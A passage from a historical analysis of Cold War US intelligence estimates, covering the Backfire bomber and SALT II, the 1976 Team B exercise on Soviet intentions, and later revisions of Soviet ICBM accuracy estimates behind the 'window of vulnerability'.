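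The treaty did not define a heavy bomber by its range. According to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the definition covered the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Bear and Bison, and future types that could do a heavy bomber's job "in a manner similar or superior" to these four. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already used almost the same words to argue that the Backfire should count as a heavy bomber. On range alone they were wrong, because American analysts credited the Bison with a radius of 3,200 nautical miles, more than even the older, higher estimate for the Backfire. The Backfire's speed and weapons were better grounds for their argument.

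Critics had several good objections to the settlement. The Soviet statement was unsigned and stood outside the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *SALT II Treaty in the Senate* (1980) examined the legal force of such a document, which was uncertain. A refueling probe that has been removed is also easy to put back on. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1978 that the United States was exempting the Backfire to protect the FB-111 and its other nuclear-armed tactical aircraft, and that the Soviet bomber added to the military threat whatever the negotiators called it. The Backfire did add to the threat at least in Europe and to ships at sea, where SALT did not limit it.

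The promise on production was worth more than its critics acknowledged. The Soviets had built 131 Backfires by the summer of 1979. A limit of 30 a year would have allowed them about 325 by the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire, close to the 300 that the Ford administration had considered accepting. The Senate never approved the treaty, but the Soviets kept roughly to the limit.

### Five hundred Backfires

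In 1983 some American officials suspected that the Soviets were building more than the 30 Backfires a year that Brezhnev had promised as a limit. Photo interpreters checked by counting the aircraft at the factory, the test centers and the air bases in satellite pictures from each summer since 1969. Their study, the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), found that the Soviets had built 122 in the four years since the promise, or 30.5 a year, and no more than 31 in any year. On a strict reading, the Soviets had exceeded the limit by one aircraft in each of two years.

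The same count can be used to check Team B's forecast. In December 1976 Team B, whose briefers included Keegan, expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984." The Space Review gives the number in 1984 as 235. That may include only aircraft in service, because the photo interpreters had already counted 253 built by July 1983. If production continued at the same rate, the total would have reached about 270 by early 1984. By either figure, Team B expected roughly twice as many Backfires as there were.

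The Soviets had built about 62 Backfires by the middle of 1976, including 17 in the latest year. To reach 500 by early 1984, they would have had to build an average of nearly 60 a year. Team B cited photographs of a substantial expansion at the Kazan factory as a sign that output might rise even faster than the team expected. When Keegan made a similar point, CIA analysts replied that 20 percent more floor space need not mean more bombers, since the Soviets could use the space to service finished ones.

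Brezhnev's promise partly excuses Team B, because the Soviets held production down after 1979. But they had never built more than 31 aircraft in a year before the promise, so the limit did not force them to cut production from anywhere near 60 a year. The factory was still building Backfires when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it had made just under 500 when production ended in 1993.

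## Team B and the question of Soviet intentions, 1976

The Backfire took up only a few pages of Team B's report, which was mainly about why Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons. The idea for the exercise came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work for the White House. Its members in the mid-1970s included the physicist Edward Teller, the former Treasury secretary George Shultz and the heads of several technology companies. The board thought the NIEs had been underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons.

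### How the exercise came about

In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorize a competitive analysis, in which a second team would study the estimators' evidence and the two would compare conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that William Colby, then DCI, replied for all the agency heads that the board should first examine an NIE already under way. In *Team B* (1986), Richard Pipes gives a blunter reason, that Colby did not want outsiders "second-guessing" his staff. Pipes led the panel that wrote the rival estimate, so he is hardly a neutral witness. His dates are also unreliable, since he has the board approaching President Nixon in early 1975, months after Nixon resigned.

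Colby had current and recently retired CIA staff review the agency's past estimates of Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The board's executive secretary later said that their roughly 75-page study was so damning that George Bush, Colby's successor, had to accept an outside check. The board had meanwhile found weaknesses in the NIE that Colby offered it, and in April 1976 it repeated its request. Bush agreed, and by June he and the board had settled the ground rules.

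The exercise used three outside panels. One studied Soviet air defenses, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, under Richard Pipes, studied strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means only Pipes's panel. "Team A" was the group of analysts already drafting that year's National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8. Team A included military analysts who often disagreed with the CIA, so it was less unified than its name suggests.

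Pipes was a Harvard historian of Russia with little technical background. He said the CIA turned to him after two other candidates fell through. He took two generals, John Vogt and Jasper Welch, from the agency's list of possible members and proposed nine other people, of whom the CIA accepted seven. They included Paul Nitze, Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the arms control agency. Team B stated that the organizers had deliberately chosen people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The members had at most twelve weeks, and they conceded that this was too little time and had left flaws in the report.

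The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) contains the minutes of the panel's meetings. On 18 August the members agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the NIE rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The full set of documents would not be ready for another five days. Several members knew these estimates from years of reading or helping to write them, but the panel had settled on the main fault before examining the file together. A week later Pipes described the task more openly, as seeing whether the data allowed a different estimate of the threat and, if they did, making the strongest case for it.

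### The argument

Team B argued in five steps:

1. American estimators relied on satellites and listening devices, which reveal weapons but not purposes. They therefore wrote at length about each Soviet missile and very little about why the Soviet Union was building it.
2. Nobody can interpret a weapon without some idea of what it is for. Because the estimators did not work out Soviet aims openly, they unconsciously borrowed American ones. They assumed that Soviet leaders regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, would rather spend money on living standards than on arms, and would slow down once they had a secure deterrent.
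3. Soviet military writers rejected mutual deterrence. They treated nuclear weapons as one instrument of policy among many and taught that a country could fight a nuclear war and win it.
4. Soviet forces were growing beyond anything deterrence required, and the Soviet Union was also building civil defenses and protected command posts.
5. Soviet leaders therefore wanted superiority that they could use. Ideally they would be able to win a nuclear war. Failing that, they wanted enough of an advantage to exploit their larger conventional forces without fearing that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons.

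Team B thought Soviet leaders preferred to win without starting a nuclear war and wanted nuclear superiority mainly to paralyze American resistance. It declined to say how likely the Soviets were to succeed, but warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

### How well the premises hold up

In February 1977 the staff serving the whole intelligence community drafted a review of these charges, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977). They compared them with estimates going back to 1960 and agreed that analysts had made too little use of "soft" evidence, such as military writings and informants' reports. The neglect was worst in the late 1960s, and analysts had since begun to correct it. The reviewers also blamed the estimates' readers, because the Defense Department seemed satisfied with estimates of forces, while the State Department and the National Security Council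 staff had shown no interest in the agencies' views of Soviet policy.

Team B criticized the practice of inferring Soviet aims from hardware, but it did the same thing itself. American intelligence had identified over 700 Soviet facilities built to withstand nuclear attack, about half of them for senior military commands. Team B called this "clear evidence" that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war and had not accepted mutual deterrence. But a government that wanted only to deter an attack would also protect its commanders, because an enemy who could kill them in a first strike might escape retaliation. The bunkers were about as likely under either theory, so they were little evidence for one over the other.

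The charge of mirror-imaging was stronger, and the CIA reviewers upheld it in general. The missile forecasts of the 1960s are the clearest case. The reviewers thought that analysts who had understood the Soviet missile force as an outgrowth of the artillery would have expected the Soviets to want more missiles than the United States, not just as many. They rejected the charge for antisubmarine warfare and beam weapons, where the estimators had openly discussed how Soviet and American approaches differed. They were harsher on the rest of Team B's case, writing that the alternative view of Soviet aims "is asserted, not documented."

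Showing that Soviet leaders did not think like Americans still left Team B to establish what they did think. Team B argued that Russia had invaded other countries more often than it had been invaded, and that a regime lacking popular consent had to keep expanding to justify itself. Historians can debate both claims, but an analyst could not use either to determine how many missiles the Soviet government wanted or what risks it would take to use them.

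Soviet officers did write about fighting and winning a nuclear war, and the CIA reviewers agreed that the Soviet military had considered something like assured destruction under Khrushchev and then dropped it in the mid-1960s. (Mutual assured destruction is the theory that neither side will attack if both can destroy the attacker afterward.) Team B was also right that the NIEs treated deterrence and the ability to fight a war as alternatives, when a Soviet general could believe that the best way to deter a war was to be ready to win one.

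But officers are supposed to plan for victory if war comes, and their plans do not show that political leaders expect to gain by starting one. Pipes himself cites an American example from 1982, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was asked whether the United States expected to win a nuclear war and answered that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. A Soviet analyst using Team B's method could have taken this as proof that the United States was seeking a usable superiority. Team B illustrated Soviet strategic thinking with a passage stating that strategy depends totally on policy. If so, the leaders' policy mattered most, and it was harder to find in military journals than strategy was.

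Team B's rules for reading Soviet statements also made its conclusion hard to disprove. The members held that Soviet leaders had to mean what they told their own people, and that their reassuring remarks to foreigners were probably attempts to influence opinion abroad. They acknowledged that Soviet leaders had been cautious, and had backed out of confrontations with the United States even when doing so was humiliating, but attributed this to military weakness that was now ending. Aggressive statements or actions therefore counted as evidence for the theory, while conciliatory ones did not count against it. The members disagreed more in private. On 8 September, according to CIA minutes, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a "fringe benefit." Vogt disagreed and said they would rather avoid war.

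Team B claimed that the Soviet buildup exceeded the needs of deterrence, but it did not calculate those needs. The number of missiles a deterrent requires depends on how many would survive an American attack, and Team B chose not to assess American forces. Soviet planners also had to consider China and the nuclear weapons of Britain and France. Team B's best evidence was a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970, which was twice the American estimate. This suggested that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice a great deal for their armed forces. It meant that the missiles analysts had already counted were a heavier burden than they had thought, not that there were more of them.

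Team B made a good case that the NIEs had misunderstood Soviet military thinking, and a reasonable one that the Soviets would take superiority if they could get it. It had much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders thought superiority was within reach and would act on it. Team B recognized that superiority might be only a long-term aspiration, but concluded that the Soviets saw the gap between their aspirations and their short-term objectives closing.

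### The submarine detector that nobody had found

Missile submarines were the part of the American nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack, because the Soviets could not find them at sea. Navies mainly hunt submarines by sound, but Soviet scientists were also studying non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or its wake. The 1975 NIE judged that the Soviets had "little potential for achieving success" in detecting and tracking submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years.

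Team B objected that this was too confident a forecast about research that American analysts understood poorly. Given how much the Soviets had spent, the team wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is wrong with this reasoning and also why it is tempting. Let D mean that the Soviets have deployed such a system, N that they have not, and E that American analysts have found none. Then:

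P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | N) × P(N)]

Suppose that an analyst, knowing only how much the Soviets have spent, starts with a 40 percent chance that a system exists. Suppose too that American intelligence would have noticed three out of four such systems. These numbers are only for illustration. If there is no system, analysts are certain not to find one, so P(E | N) is 1. The search changes the probabilities like this:

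| Possibility | Before the search | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, and easy enough to notice | 30% | 0% |
| Deployed, but hidden | 10% | 14% |
| Not deployed | 60% | 86% |

The chance of a hidden system rises from 10 to 14 percent, because the search has ruled out the kind that analysts would have noticed. This may be why Team B's inference felt natural. But the chance that the Soviets have deployed any system at all falls from 40 to 14 percent. If American intelligence had no hope of noticing a system, it would stay at 40 percent, but finding nothing could not raise it.

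For missing evidence to raise the total, the evidence has to be more likely to go missing when the weapon exists than when it does not. This can happen. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the Soviets would stop publishing detection research if they had a working system and a 20 percent chance that they would stop anyway. If they do stop, an analyst who started at 40 percent should move to 67 percent:

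0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67

Team B could not argue from a lack of intelligence on the Soviet research, since its own members complained that substantial intelligence existed and that the estimators had not made enough of it. There was visible research but no visible product, as one would expect from a program that had not yet succeeded.

The panel handled a similar question better on 8 September. Van Cleave, a strategic expert on the panel, had written a paper on depressed trajectories, in which a missile flies lower than usual and gives less warning. There was apparently no evidence that the Soviets had tested one. According to CIA minutes, Graham said the agencies could reasonably expect to detect such tests. Wolfowitz answered that the Soviets tended to conceal important capabilities, and Welch replied that they had little to gain by concealing this one. They were right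 to consider how likely the agencies were to see the evidence if it existed and whether the Soviets had a reason to hide it. The final report did not address these questions for submarine detection.

Team B's technical example was also weak. It cited equipment that could double the range at which an aircraft detected a submarine's magnetism, to a mile or more. An aircraft flying at 200 knots that could detect submarines a mile to either side would search 400 square miles an hour. It would need 2,500 hours to search a million square miles of ocean once, and submarines would move during the search. The Soviets did fit some attack submarines with wake sensors, so Team B's suggestion had some literal truth. But no Soviet system that could find American missile submarines across the open ocean is known to have entered service.

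The milder objection holds up better. Team B was right that a breakthrough was possible, and it sensibly called for neutral scientists to review the evidence. But the estimators had already allowed for that possibility by writing "little potential."

### The weapons forecasts

Team B's other forecasts are hard to score because many describe what the Soviets could do, with no date or probability. They matter only where they differed from the NIEs.

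| Subject | What Team B expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SS-20, a mobile missile for targets in Europe and Asia | Production in substantial numbers | About 400 in the field by 1987 |
| SS-16, a mobile ICBM | Continued development, with several warheads and better accuracy | The Soviets agreed in 1979 not to produce, test or deploy it |
| Converting SS-20s to ICBMs | The Soviets would keep the option and hide the parts | No known conversion |
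| Mobile missile defense | Mobile parts, combined with anti-aircraft missiles, could provide a significant defense | No defense against long-range missiles outside the Moscow area |
| Beam weapons | No date, but a very large effort that the Soviets expected to succeed | No deployed weapon able to stop missiles |
| Civil defense | No reason to doubt that the Soviets would reach their casualty goal | No war to test it |

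The SS-20 forecast was right but not distinctive. The agencies already had firm evidence of a large program, and most of their analysts expected the SS-20 to replace older missiles aimed at Europe and Asia.

Team B was more concerned that the Soviets could convert the SS-20, which consisted of the first two stages of the SS-16, into a missile able to reach the United States by adding the third stage. Nobody could tell the two missiles apart in a covered launcher. The worry was legitimate, and Team B was right that the NIEs should have discussed it. The SALT II negotiators took it seriously enough to ban production of the SS-16 and its third stage. The Reagan administration later charged that the Soviets had probably kept a few SS-16s at Plesetsk, but the force that Team B feared never appeared. The Soviets began deploying a mobile ICBM in 1985, but it was a different missile, the SS-25.

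Team B was right that the Soviets were still interested in missile defense after the 1972 treaty limiting it. The Soviets later rebuilt the system around Moscow. But Team B also thought that mobile radars and interceptors, combined with the thousands of anti-aircraft missiles already in place, might provide a significant defense, and they never did.

Team B reasoned about beam weapons much as it had about submarine detection. It took the expensive and vigorous Soviet research on lasers and particle beams as a sign that the Soviets expected success sooner than Americans did. The Soviets may have expected this, but their effort was poor evidence that the weapons would work, since governments also spend heavily on research that fails. Team B also thought the Soviets would probably combine beam weapons with their antisatellite program in the foreseeable future.

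The civil defense forecast can at least be checked against Team B's own figures. The members cited a Soviet manual claiming that preparations could hold losses to 5 to 8 percent of the urban population, and said that analysts at the Strategic Air Command had found this feasible. They put annual Soviet spending at the equivalent of about $1 billion, though some analysts thought this too low. For a population of some 255 million, that was about $4 each. This seems too little to have built blast shelters for most city dwellers, so the plan must have depended on evacuating them in time. The NIE drafters thought an evacuation would take several days' warning. Team B had a stronger case when it complained that the 1974 NIE had dismissed the whole program in one sentence, apparently without a serious study.

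### The confrontation and the leak

The two teams exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. By Pipes's account the meeting was a rout. The CIA had put forward young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, against generals and former senior officials, and one of the analysts could not answer Team B's first question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also criticized the agencies for the mismatch. Because the teams were so unequal in seniority, the outcome is weak evidence of which one was right about the Soviet Union.

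By then the exercise was no longer secret. The *Boston Globe* described it on 20 October, and on 26 December the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a new estimate found the Soviets seeking superiority. Pipes had given the *Times* reporter a short interview. He says that Bush had already spoken to the reporter and that a senior CIA official encouraged him to do the same. The Senate committee could not determine who leaked the story. According to CIA minutes, Team B's members discussed on 2 December how to bring their report to a wider audience, including through declassification and unclassified articles. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would discredit them. Their interest in publicity explains why others suspected them of the leak, but it does not prove they were responsible.

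The story broke as Jimmy Carter, who had promised to pursue SALT II and cut defense spending, was about to become president. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing Secretary of State, called the exercise an effort to "sabotage SALT II." Pipes answers that the board had proposed the exercise in 1975, long before anyone knew Carter would win. This is a good reply to the claim that the exercise was a plot against Carter, but it does not answer the charge that someone leaked the results to influence him.

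Pipes also complained that critics asked about Team B's motives but never asked whether it was right. The complaint was fair, but Team B had treated the estimators much the same way. It traced what the NIEs said about the cost of Soviet missile defenses from 1967 to 1972 and found that the emphasis shifted along with American policy on missile defense and arms control. Team B called this a "strong circumstantial case" for political influence. But the Soviet program and the negotiations were changing in the same years, which would also have led honest analysts to change their emphasis. The CIA reviewers found no sign of collusion and concluded that the forecasts of the 1960s were low because analysts had concentrated on the missiles then under construction.

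### Did Team B change the estimate?

Pipes says that Team A's October draft differed little from earlier NIEs, but that the estimate Team A gave the advisory board on 2 December agreed with Team B "in all essential points." He suspects that Bush ordered the changes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence denied a press report that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees."

Published descriptions of the 1976 NIE suggest a smaller change than Pipes claims. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sided with Team B, wrote that the NIE acknowledged that the Soviets thought in terms of winning wars, but that it still judged both countries' forces by the standard of mutual assured destruction. The main text kept the CIA's view of the Backfire despite the dissents. Wallop noted that dissenters had only recently won the right to present their views in parallel text instead of short footnotes.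 This made the harsher view more prominent, but the DCI had not adopted it.

The NIEs had also begun to change before Team B existed. The 1975 estimate, which Team B quoted, raised the "elusive question" of whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of nuclear superiority. Analysts were watching the Soviets deploy a new generation of missiles, which would have made them more pessimistic anyway. Team B may have sped up the change, but comparing the estimates before and after cannot show by how much.

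### What the Senate committee found

The Senate committee considered outside review legitimate. It found that the two technical panels had worked well, with real give-and-take between the teams, and that Pipes's panel had made some valid criticisms and useful suggestions about procedure. But it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome, and that the panel had spent much of its effort criticizing old NIEs when it was supposed to produce alternative estimates. Pipes replied in 1986 that an alternative estimate would have achieved little if the agencies then went back to the same methods.

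The committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He was right in the long run, but in 1978 the committee had no way to settle what Soviet leaders intended. It could still judge whether the procedure was likely to produce a sound answer.

Two other senators drew opposite conclusions. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the NIE bleaker. He pointed out that Defense had more people on Team A than either the CIA or State, so the harder view was already represented. Daniel Patrick Moynihan saw nothing wrong with the selection. He argued that the NIEs had been too low for years, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them, just as a panel set up in 1962 might have consisted of skeptics about the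 missile gap. His argument works for numbers of missiles, where events had shown who was wrong, but this panel's subject was Soviet intentions, and events had not yet settled that question.

### What a fair competition would need

Team B argued one side, as a lawyer's brief does, but no team argued the other, since Team A's estimate was meant to be balanced. A reader who split the difference between them would end up closer to Team B's position than the evidence warranted, however honest both teams were. The advisory board could have avoided this by also appointing a panel to argue that the NIEs exaggerated the threat, or by asking a single panel with mixed views for its best estimate. The Senate committee recommended the second approach. But mixed panels tend to compromise, which Moynihan and Wallop wanted to avoid, so two opposed panels may be better when the aim is to expose weak assumptions.

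Panels with opposing views would also guard against overcorrecting for the last error. At a meeting on 9 September, a participant whose name is redacted in the CIA minutes said that American estimates alternated between overestimation and underestimation. If so, a panel of hard-liners would help correct underestimates but make overestimates worse. Team B recommended bringing in different outsiders about every two years, but it did not suggest varying their outlook.

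The competition would also need teams of similar seniority and a referee with no stake in the result. Both teams should answer the same questions. In 1976, Team A had to cover the whole Soviet strategic force, while Team B chose the topics on which it thought the NIEs were weakest. Each team should say what evidence would change its mind. For Team B, that might have been several more years of growing Soviet strength without bolder Soviet behavior.

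Team B proposed that every major estimate include a review of the past two to ten years of estimates on the same subject, written by analysts who had not worked on them. This was probably its best idea, and such a review would have been just as useful for judging Team B's own report. But a reviewer can score only forecasts that are specific enough to be proved wrong. Team B's forecast of "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984 could be checked against satellite photographs, but its claim that Soviet missile defense "could" become significant was too vague to test.

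## Soviet missile accuracy and the "window of vulnerability"

The "window of vulnerability" was a period, expected to begin in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would supposedly be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos. This depended mainly on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which one of the other outside panels studied in 1976. The argument had begun in 1969 over the SS-9, the largest Soviet ICBM.

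### The SS-9 dispute

In August 1968 the Soviets began testing the SS-9 with three warheads instead of one. If the three fell in a cluster, they might help the missile get past American defenses, but they would be less effective against a silo than a single large warhead. If the missile could aim each warhead at a separate target, as a MIRV does, one SS-9 could attack three silos.

President Nixon was then asking Congress for Safeguard, a missile defense system meant partly to protect the silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. According to Time's *Busload of Megatons*, he told a press conference in 1969 that the "footprints" of the Soviet test warheads matched the layout of the Minuteman fields.

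The National Intelligence Estimate expressed doubt that the missile carried a MIRV, contradicting a recent public statement by Defense Secretary Laird. In June 1969, Garthoff reports, Kissinger asked the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, to "clarify" the passage. At Helms's request, the estimators reviewed it and changed the wording but not the basic finding. A few months later Laird objected, through an aide, to a paragraph in the next estimate. The paragraph said that even if the Soviets sought superiority, they would not find it feasible to build a force that could attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted the paragraph, and the State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a dissent.

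Extracts from that second estimate survive in a file that Smith (1970), in *SS-9 Tests*, sent to Kissinger. The estimators had evidence from seven tests, and it pointed both ways:

- After leaving the missile, the warheads followed simple ballistic paths, with no guidance of their own.
- The mechanism on the missile seemed more sophisticated than a simple cluster would need.
- To hit real silos, the Soviets would have to vary the size, shape and direction of the pattern in which the warheads fell. The tests showed only very slight variations, and the agencies disagreed over whether these were intentional.

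The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Navy and the Air Force thought a MIRV was the more plausible explanation, partly because the pattern was about as wide as the spacing between Minuteman silos. They conceded that the Soviets had not demonstrated the necessary variations. Nixon had also used the match in spacing as evidence, but it was weak evidence, because a cluster meant to get past missile defenses would also have to be spread out so that one interceptor could not destroy all three warheads.

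The main text left the question open, a weaker position than the June draft's, but it did say that testing would settle the matter. To develop a MIRV of this kind, the Soviets would have to test varied patterns, and American intelligence would probably notice. By April 1970 the Soviets had carried out seventeen tests, which Helms told Kissinger was usually a complete Soviet test program. Within a year or so of the dispute, all the agencies accepted that this version of the SS-9 had no MIRV.

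History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA* says Helms spent most of 1969 telling the White House that there was no MIRV, until he gave in. It treats his 1970 memorandum as proof that he had been right, but the memorandum cannot prove that because censors removed nearly everything in it except the number of tests. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* also complicate this account. When Nixon asked whether the multiple warhead was a first-strike weapon, Helms answered, "oh, yes sir, it is," though the notes are abbreviated and may not capture what he meant. In June 1969, Grose reported in *Soviet Nuclear Intentions* that the agencies had agreed that the Soviets were not then striving for a first-strike capability.

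Intelligence officials did face pressure, though Helms's own position is unclear. John Huizenga, a former chairman of the Board of National Estimates, told a U.S. Senate committee in 1976 that intelligence people had in recent years been told to "get on the team." He thought a sound relationship between intelligence and policy had broken down when that happened. The Senate approved Safeguard in August 1969 after splitting almost evenly over it.

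### Why accuracy matters more than explosive power

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its warheads are expected to land. A concrete silo can survive a nuclear explosion unless it is very close. The distance within which a given warhead destroys a given silo is its lethal radius. If warheads scatter evenly around the aim point, the chance that one of them lands within the lethal radius is:

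kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the probability is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. Suppose that the lethal radius is 300 meters, a figure chosen only for illustration. With a CEP of 470 meters, the exponent is 0.41, and the silo has a 75 percent chance of surviving one warhead. It has a 57 percent chance of surviving two, if they miss independently of each other. The other rows follow in the same way:

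| CEP (meters) | Silo destroyed by one warhead | By two warheads | Silos left out of 1,000 after two each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 25% | 43% | 570 |
| 400 | 32% | 54% | 460 |
| 280 | 55% | 80% | 200 |
| 220 | 72% | 92% | 80 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, small changes in accuracy matter a great deal. Explosive power matters less, since the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP is as effective against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful. This is why a MIRV could threaten silos. Dividing a missile's payload among several warheads makes each one much weaker, but a modest improvement in accuracy can make up for it.

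The table overstates the attacker's success in some respects. Some missiles fail, and if only 85 percent of them work, two warheads aimed at each silo with a CEP of 280 meters destroy about 72 percent of the silos instead of 80. The first explosion may also destroy the second warhead as it arrives. And if the whole force is aimed slightly wrong, both warheads are likely to miss in the same direction, so the second adds less than the formula implies.

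### How the estimates moved

The first Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs were the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Podvig (2008) recounts in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that American agencies agreed in 1974 that the CEP of these missiles was no better than about 470 meters. The agencies thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve 280 meters. On those figures, the Soviets would not have a significant ability to destroy silos until the mid-to-late 1980s.

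Analysts knew such numbers were uncertain. In the 1969 estimate, they were confident they could detect a Soviet effort to improve accuracy, but thought they "probably could not determine the precise accuracy achieved."

The accuracy panel in the 1976 exercise argued that the agencies were underestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The agencies at first disputed this, but in NIEs after 1976 they generally assumed a CEP of about 400 meters for the missiles already deployed. In the illustration above, that change increases the share of silos destroyed by two warheads each from 43 to 54 percent.

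A much larger revision came after the Soviets began testing improved versions of all three missiles in October 1977. American analysts apparently took these for the generation they had expected in the 1980s, and they estimated a CEP of 220 to 280 meters. At that accuracy, two warheads per silo would destroy 80 percent or more of the silos.

Garthoff denies that the outside panel influenced these estimates and attributes the change to the tests, which went better than analysts had expected. Podvig considers the panel somewhat more important. The two accounts are compatible if the panel contributed to the first, smaller revision and the tests produced the second, which contributed most to the alarm.

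The predicted date of high danger to the Minuteman force moved with the accuracy estimates. The following dates are Garthoff's:

| Estimate | High threat to Minuteman expected |
|---|---|
| 1973 | by 1982 |
| Late 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 | early 1990s |

By the late 1970s, Americans debating the nuclear balance often assumed that the Soviets could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of their own. The United States had 1,054 silos, including 54 for older Titan missiles, and 210 SS-18s with ten warheads each would supply almost exactly two warheads per silo. The 1978 NIE projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive such an attack. The 1981 NIE put the expected damage at 75 to 80 percent at the time, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

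The estimators did not correct the accuracy figures until early 1984. According to a later account cited by Podvig, the SS-19's estimated CEP rose from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles (about 220 to 390 meters) in 1985. In the next NIE, they predicted that the danger would come ten years later than previously estimated.

U.S. intelligence also overestimated how many warheads the Soviets would deploy. Garthoff finds that from 1978 to 1985 even the low end of each year's forecast was too high. This error mattered less for the threat to American silos, because by 1979 the Soviet Union already had enough warheads to aim two at each silo. It had nearly 500 ICBMs with MIRVs, carrying about 3,000 warheads, but the missiles lacked accuracy.

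### What the Soviet records show

Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official documents and his own notes. The papers are now at the Hoover Institution in California. They give accuracies for each Soviet missile:

| Missile | Entered service | American estimate of CEP (meters) | Soviet figure (meters) |
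|---|---|---|---|
| First SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1974–75 | no better than 470, later about 400 | 650–700 |
| Improved versions | 1979 | 220–280 | 350–430 |
| SS-18 Mod 5 and SS-24 in silos | 1988 | | 220 |

The improved missiles were a real advance, and American analysts were right that the 1977–78 tests had gone well, but they overestimated the missiles' accuracy. The Soviets eventually built missiles as accurate as the Americans feared, but they did not decide to develop them until 1983.

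The first row also casts doubt on the accuracy panel's contribution. The original American estimate set a limit of 470 meters, which was consistent with the true figure. The agencies then moved to about 400, which was further from it. Garthoff writes that American analysts tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s and may then have overcompensated. He drew largely on a 1989 CIA review that lacked the Soviet figures. The Kataev papers do not support him, at least for this generation of missiles.

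Podvig put these accuracies and the warhead yields into a simple model of an attack with two warheads per silo. He assumed that a Minuteman silo fails at a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi), that 85 percent of the missiles work, and that no warhead destroys another. With the American estimates of accuracy and yield, the model agreed with the results in the NIEs, which suggests that the NIEs' errors came from their inputs rather than their calculations. With the Soviet numbers, the force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

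Podvig's evidence has limits. Most of it comes from one official's papers. Soviet designers recorded a "maximum error," which covers about 97 percent of warheads, and Podvig divided it by 2.3 to get the CEP. This is sound if the misses follow a normal distribution. The tests he cites covered about 6,300 kilometers, but a missile fired at an American silo would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000. Accuracy usually gets worse with distance, so the CEP in an attack would probably have been larger than in the tests. However, he also notes that simple models tend to understate what an attacker can do.

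Podvig goes too far when he concludes that the Soviets could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his own result for 1991. Even before 1991, two warheads per silo would have destroyed about 52 percent of silos, assuming the illustrative lethal radius of 300 meters, his CEP of 370 meters for the improved SS-18, and 85 percent of missiles working. By 1985 the improved SS-18s and SS-19s carried nearly 5,000 warheads, enough for such an attack. It is safer to conclude that the American estimates were about ten years early, and that in the mid-1980s the Soviets could perhaps have destroyed half of the Minuteman force rather than nine-tenths.

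American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet silos would withstand an attack. This affected their estimates of residual potential, a measure that Paul Nitze promoted in 1976 and the NIEs used until 1981. It compared the total payload each side's missiles could still carry after a first exchange. In the 1978 NIE, analysts estimated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig's figure for 1979 is about 300. Only 24 percent of Soviet silos were then built to withstand 1,500 psi, and 41 percent could withstand no more than 150 psi. Podvig contrasts this with American estimates of 5,000 psi and even 15,000 to 25,000 psi, but researchers outside the government derived those estimates from a NATO target list, so the NIE drafters may have used different numbers.

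### The silos and the deterrent

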